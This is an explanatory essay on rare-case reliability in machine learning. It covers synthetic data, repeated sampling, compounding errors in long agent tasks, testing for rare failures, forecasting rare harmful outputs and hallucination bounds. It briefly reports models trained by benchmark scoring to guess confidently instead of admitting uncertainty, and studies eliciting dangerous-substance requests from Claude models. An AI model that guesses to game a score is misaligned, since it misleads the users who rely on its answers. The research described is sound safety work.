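When a dataset contains too few examples of a rare case, a model or a simulator can produce more. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works well in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can attempt many problems, a program can discard the wrong answers, and the correct ones become training data.

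Training on generated examples can turn a model's occasional success into a dependable skill. But the model must already have some chance of success, as the Dwarkesh Podcast points out. If it solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to produce each usable example. At one in a billion, the method is impractical, and at zero it produces nothing. Developers therefore also pay human experts in many fields for worked examples.

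Facts are harder to generate because a model can't check most of them by reasoning. A model that doesn't know the symptoms of a rare disease can write a thousand fluent case reports that are all wrong. Rewriting a real document is safer. It adds no new facts, but it turns one page into many differently worded versions, and training on them helps a model use a fact rather than just repeat the page.

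Su and colleagues also trained a text generator without any checker, rewarding it when its text reduced another model's loss on a stored sample of earlier generated text. Training the second model on the resulting text improved its average score on a set of language-understanding tests more than training it on text from an unchanged generator did. But the reward measures whether text contains learnable structure, which a consistent set of falsehoods also contains.

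A driving simulator with accurate physics avoids this problem because the developer decides what happens in each scene. It can show a mattress falling off a lorry in any weather and at any speed, but only if somebody has thought to include that hazard.

### Repeated sampling

All of these methods change training or the model itself. Another approach is to let a finished model try the same problem many times. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

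1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when researchers averaged the success rate over whole sets of problems, they found that its negative logarithm fell only as a power of k. This negative logarithm is close to the failure rate when failures are few.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why failure can fall exponentially on each problem but follow a power law on average. They examined up to 10,000 attempts by Pythia models at each of 128 mathematics problems. Failure on each problem fell exponentially, but some problems had such a low probability of success per attempt, p, that they remained unsolved after thousands of attempts. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mainly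 those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems below a given p is proportional to p^b, the average failure rate is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that a power law in the average requires a power law in the share of very hard problems.

Suppose a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is 10% for half of the problems in a test, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. Each tenfold drop in p halves the number of problems, so b is about 0.3.

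| Attempts per problem | Failure on a 1% problem | Failure on a 0.1% problem | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the average failure rate, although any single problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost certainly solved within a hundredfold increase in attempts. The mathematics is nearly the same as for the memorising learner, with attempts in place of training examples. The main difference is that this average counts every problem equally, whereas Hutter weights each item by its frequency.

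Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the exponent without thousands of attempts at every problem. They fit a curve to the distribution of p and calculate the exponent from it, which takes between 100 and 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. They have to assume the shape of the curve for problems with no successes. If the model never solved a problem in 10,000 attempts, p may be one in 100,000 or zero, and more attempts will help only in the first case.

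### How training changes the value of another attempt

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, calculated how the exponent for repeated attempts depends on the amount of training data. One can picture a model's attempts at a problem as numbers scattered around a centre, with success if one of them lands close enough to the right answer. Success can be unlikely because the attempts scatter very widely. It can also be unlikely because the centre is in the wrong place and the attempts all cluster around it, so that the model keeps making nearly the same mistake. (Levi's own calculation makes the correct answer vary instead of the attempts, but shows that this doesn't affect the exponent.)

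More training data moves the centre closer to the right answer but doesn't narrow the scatter. The exponent is

b = min(β, γ)

where β depends only on how the scatter varies between problems, and γ is inversely proportional to the average squared error of the centre. In Levi's linear model, this squared error eventually falls in proportion to the number of training examples, so γ doubles when the data double. If γ is 0.5 with 100,000 examples and β is 3, the exponent increases until there are 600,000 examples and then stays at 3. Further data still lowers the failure rate by a constant factor. Levi concludes that developers should spend computation on training until the exponent is close to its limit, then on more attempts.

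Simulations confirmed the predictions, and two tests with real data showed similar behaviour, one on images that people label differently and one on school mathematics problems. However, the theory covers only the training of a network's last layer, and its limit applies to the average. In a sparse region, the centre would presumably stay in the wrong place for longer, so extra attempts would help least where the model has seen the fewest examples.

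The effect of extra attempts on the data exponent depends on whether mistakes are random. If every problem had the same failure rate, and this rate fell as D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of training data, then the chance that two independent attempts both fail would fall as D^(−0.6). If the model fails because it lacks a fact, the second attempt is no better than the first.

Both theories also assume a perfect checker. Without one, a developer might pick the answer that the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer to an unusual question 1% of the time and a familiar wrong answer 60% of the time, this method will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

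### New problems in well-covered fields

Current models can solve many problems that aren't in their training data. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. It went through the problems once and couldn't check its results against the answer key, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the score. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions.

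The problems were new, but Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. One is to find the Page time, a quantity in black-hole physics, in a four-dimensional space-time. A published paper solves the five-dimensional version, so the solver has to find or remember that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

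Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, which suggests that it has memorised a large part of the physics literature. The test is therefore more like recognising a cow on a beach, a familiar object in an unfamiliar setting, than recalling a rare fact. Nobody had published the answers, but the training data contained many examples of the methods. Some of the physicists had used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few solutions had leaked.

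A model can't use reasoning to work out an arbitrary fact, such as the research field of an obscure computer scientist. Consistent with this, reasoning helped mainly with facts that models had already stored in Calderon and Yona's tests.

Machine learning is also a well-covered field, yet models did much worse when they had to invent something in it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a training technique. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when adjusted for its slower training. Sol also seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

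A model can therefore fail even when the parts are familiar, if it has to choose among a vast number of ways to combine them. The physics problems usually specified the setting and sometimes the technique, much as Redhardt's networks received a description of the modules. Astra missed only one of them, an inverse problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

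Success was also harder to recognise in the research task, because a training run's score depends partly on luck. Both models repeated nearly identical runs, which allowed random variation to be mistaken for progress. If a useless technique has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one run, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Repeated sampling is powerful because the chance of at least one success grows in this way, but with an unreliable checker the chance of a false success grows too.

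The two studies mostly tested different models, so newer models might have closed the gap. Epoch AI did try GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised details of the method. It got the highest score by partly reimplementing that method but still fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar divide, in which agents make progress where success is easy to verify but, on early evidence from two case studies, can't yet handle open-ended research.

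### Which methods change the exponent

On logarithmic axes, a method that lowers the constant moves the error curve down, and one that raises the exponent makes it steeper. In a region with a data exponent of 0.1, halving the constant reduces error as much as training on 1,024 times as much data. Halving the error again by adding data would still take 1,024 times as much data.

The table combines the experiments with what the theories imply, since few of the experiments measured an exponent for rare cases directly.

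| Method | Effect on rare-case error | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | Lower constant, up to a limit | Examples in the training data |
| Document retrieval | Lower constant | A document that states the fact |
| Memory banks | Lower constant, and a larger exponent if interference is the obstacle | Examples in the training data |
| Oversampling one group | Lower constant for that group | Knowledge of which group is weak |
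| Selection across the whole tail | Larger exponent per example used, but not per example collected | A large pool and a measure of rarity |
| Synthetic examples | Lower constant for the chosen cases | Knowledge of the gap, and a checker, source or simulator |
| Repeated sampling | Power law in attempts, steeper with more training data up to a limit | A way to check answers |

Retrieval, memory banks and repeated passes work even if nobody knows where the model is weak, but they depend on material already collected. If a situation is missing from the data, a developer has to notice that before anyone can record or simulate the situation.

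## Showing and detecting reliability where data are scarce

A developer can notice a gap in coverage if a test happens to include a case the model gets wrong, or if the model flags an input as unfamiliar. Both methods become less likely to help as failures become rarer. Safety targets also concern failure rates, while scaling laws describe loss, so developers have to relate loss to failure rate before they can judge how much data a target requires.

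### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. If the failure rate fell in proportion to excess error, and excess error fell with the amount of data D as D^(−b), another nine would take 10^(1/b) times as much data. That multiplier is about 3,700 with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 and about 500 with the replication's 0.37.

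But excess loss does not determine how often a model fails. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 99%, the loss on that question falls by half a nat, but the model's answer doesn't change. If training raises it from 45% to 55% and there is only one other possible answer, the loss falls by only 0.2 nats, but the model goes from always getting the question wrong to always getting it right. Rare failures also hardly affect the average loss. Adding a nine of reliability could therefore take much more or much less data than the formula implies.

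Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He guessed that the team had gained two or three nines in about five years. If "work" means collecting data, his claim contradicts the power law, under which each nine takes hundreds or thousands of times as much data as the one before.

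Constant work per nine is also hard to reconcile with repairing failures one by one. If failure types follow a Zipf distribution with z = 2 and engineers remove the most common type first, the failure rate remaining after r repairs is proportional to 1/r, so each additional nine requires ten times as many repairs in total. The work per nine stays constant only if the frequencies fall much faster than in a Zipf distribution, or if better tools and larger fleets make each year of work more productive. Karpathy's remark is an impression from one project in which the methods, data and computers all improved, so it describes the pace of the whole engineering effort, not the return on data alone.

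### Small errors in long tasks

Extra nines of reliability matter most in long tasks. If a task has N necessary steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when p = 0.99, this probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
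| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each additional nine of per-step reliability allows tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Longer tasks are also more likely to include rare situations. If one step in 1,000 involves a situation that the model gets wrong half the time, the average error per step is 0.05%, but a task of 1,000 steps fails about 39% of the time.

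The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of tasks, the agent succeeds on 99% of tasks however long they are. Recovering from errors also raises the success rate, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one.

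A model can also make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the text it is working from. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, calls this self-conditioning. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but asking it to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Sinha's team found self-conditioning at every model size they compared, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

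Repeating each step can raise the success rate well above p^N. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 dependent tool calls. It became reliable when the researchers had it repeat the basic operations and compare the results. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, only 14% of such runs would succeed. A majority vote among three attempts at each step would reduce the error per step to 0.03% and raise the success rate to 94%. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time, which may be why it barely improved results in one of the Sinha team's tests.

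Experiments on real software tasks show that extrapolating to high reliability is uncertain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the agent completes half the time. The agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, and the study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon confidently.

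In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% horizon would then be only 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. Later studies fitted curves in which the failure rate declines as the task goes on, and Ord now considers a decline more likely.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't reveal whether the failure rate falls during each task or the average falls because runs on hard tasks fail early. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant failure rate of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average rate among runs that haven't yet failed starts at 5.5% and drops to 1.5% after 30 minutes, because by then most runs on the hard tasks have failed. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two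 explanations.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to the estimated horizon at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. If the failure rate instead declines, by an amount in the middle of the range fitted to leading models, the 99% horizon is about two minutes.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a model fails with probability f on each input. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)^n, or about e^(−fn). This equals 5% when fn is about 3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about

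3/n

A million tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than three inputs in a million. This gives little evidence about a situation that makes up one input in 100,000, because the test set contains only about ten examples of it. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. If the situation makes up one input in a million, the test set may not contain it at all.

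Showing that a model's failure rate is below f in a situation with probability p takes about 3/(fp) ordinary inputs, even if the model never fails. For f = 1% and p = 1/100,000, this is 30 million. A developer who can recognise the situation needs only 300 examples of it, but has to find or construct them, and constructed examples may be easier than real ones. Checking 1,000 such situations takes 300,000 examples. Even then, if the model's failure rate were exactly 1% in each situation, about 50 would pass by luck.

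*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10^(−8))) without a death to show that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless fleet has now driven almost as far.

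The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death would increase the distance required. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive for more demanding comparisons. The last row of the table shows the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are safer, assuming they really are 20% safer.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
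|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row follows from needing about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths or injuries to measure a rate to within 20%. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. But these totals cover all driving. If a fleet drove a thousandth of its miles in snow, it would need 275 billion miles of ordinary driving to show that its death rate in snow was no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

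Nobody could drive these distances before releasing a product, so some of the evidence has to come from cars already in use. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, recommended that regulators allow small fleets first and raise the limit once the cars had proved safe on the road. This reduces the harm from an undiscovered fault, but the first fleets still can't provide much evidence about situations they rarely meet.

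### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

A test that records only success or failure discards information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast harmful behaviour that a small test didn't produce. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query may get only harmless answers in a short test and still have a p of one in a million.

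The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending it gives estimated scores for rarer queries than the test covers. For example, the worst query in a test of 1,000 represents roughly the top 0.1%, and the extended line can estimate the score of the worst among 100,000 queries in use, which will be somewhere near the top 0.001%. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line for many distributions when the scores are high enough.

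The line implies that −log p for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose it halves with each tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −log p of the worst query | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |

A test with 100 queries would almost certainly find nothing, but a user will probably have sent a risky query by the time the model has answered 100,000.

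Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models on generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale). Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

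Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. But when p is one in a million, a developer has to sample about a million answers to see one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it.

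The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers and users who find new applications both violate this assumption. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries.

Even without a change in distribution, the method works only if the ten worst cases resemble the rarer ones that follow. It should work when risk rises gradually, from many slightly risky queries to a few very risky ones. If a model fails only on one isolated kind of query, and the sample contains nothing like it, the ten highest scores give no warning.

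### Facts seen only once

If testers can't reach every rare case, it would help if the model signaled when it lacked the information to answer, but the way language models are trained makes this harder. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that the rate at which some models make up facts is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

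A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates the share that will be new in further text from the same source (the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass). A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly that much total probability to new statements. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. For each person whose birthday is missing from the training data, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so nearly all of the probability that the model gives to new birthdays goes to false ones.

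The bound covers only arbitrary facts that the model can't infer from others, so it doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to well-known papers, which appear many times in the training data, though limited model capacity could. The bound also requires assumptions about the unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic version becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus, and that Kalai and Vempala avoid this by assuming that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest.

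*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation and found the expected pattern, but the coefficients varied greatly with the type of model, its size and the data. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why rare facts cause hallucinations than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

More data lowers the bound slowly. If facts follow a Zipf distribution with z = 2, a hundred times as much data reduces the share of facts seen exactly once by only a factor of ten. The alternative is to give up calibration in the sense used here. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and after pretraining, developers can train a model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

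### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that later training fails to remove these errors because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks train their models to guess.

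Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for nine. This scoring gives developers a reason to train models to decline, but a model also has to estimate its own chance of being right and apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) separates declining to answer from following a stated scoring rule, a distinction that matters if users are to set the threshold themselves.

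Two other studies improved how models handle uncertainty. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) discouraged models from memorising facts during pretraining so that they would rely on supplied documents. After further training to abstain, these models reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 29.0, compared with 23.2 for ordinary models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) found that refusing to answer works badly for long answers, because the model withholds what it knows along with what it doesn't. Its method has the model commit only to the claims it considers reliable. Removing this selection lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's factual score on all five tests, in one case from 80.8 to 74.0.

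### Confidence on rare facts

Good average calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration on rare facts. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, and 1% of the questions concern rare facts. If it gets 90.5% of the common questions right and 40% of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is about 90%, so it appears well calibrated even though it is badly overconfident about the rare facts. Badhe and colleagues warn that common ways of evaluating models obscure failures in the tail.

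Research from 2026 provides only indirect evidence on whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that language models have higher perplexity (they predict the text less well) on text about obscure entities than on text about well-known ones. The models' probabilities therefore give some indication of rarity, but unusual names alone could raise perplexity even if the model knows the facts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) measures the accuracy of generated biographies and finds that even Llama 3.1 70B is unreliable on rarely mentioned people.

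Neither result shows whether a model lowers its confidence enough to match its accuracy. Researchers could test this by grouping facts by their frequency in an open training corpus and comparing stated confidence with accuracy in each group. They could also check whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong, or just declines more questions about obscure subjects. A model that declines every question about an obscure town makes few mistakes, but it can't help residents who ask about the town.

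### Detecting unfamiliar images

Image classifiers have a similar problem with objects that belong to none of their classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to recognise such inputs, usually by checking whether the classifier is uncertain or whether the input's features, meaning the classifier's internal representation of it, are far from those of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither check measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. A classifier can also be uncertain about an ordinary photograph that contains several objects, even if it was trained on many similar photographs.

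A network's features can also miss differences that are obvious to people. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537. Random guessing would score 0.5. The network hadn't learned to distinguish cats from dogs because its training didn't require it.

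Larger models learn more features, but progress is slow. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision model pre-trained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC on one difficult test was below 0.95. They describe the remaining error of over 5% as irreducible. Strictly, that holds only for linear methods that use the same features, so a model with different features could do better.

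Adding familiar data can even make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Some detection methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, on the theory that it is greatest far from the training data. As the training set grows, this uncertainty shrinks everywhere, including for unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training images.

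Training a model to be uncertain on a collection of unusual images improved its detection of new classes in most tests. But it reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, such as noisy ones. For a hospital with a new scanner, a model that reads the new scans correctly is more useful than one that flags them all.

The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the more false alarms a detector raises for each one it catches. Across 14 image models, detectors based on uncertainty missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector with these error rates raises about 500 false alarms for every unfamiliar input. Because it also misses most of the unfamiliar inputs, someone checking the alarms would go through at least 1,250 false ones for each real one.
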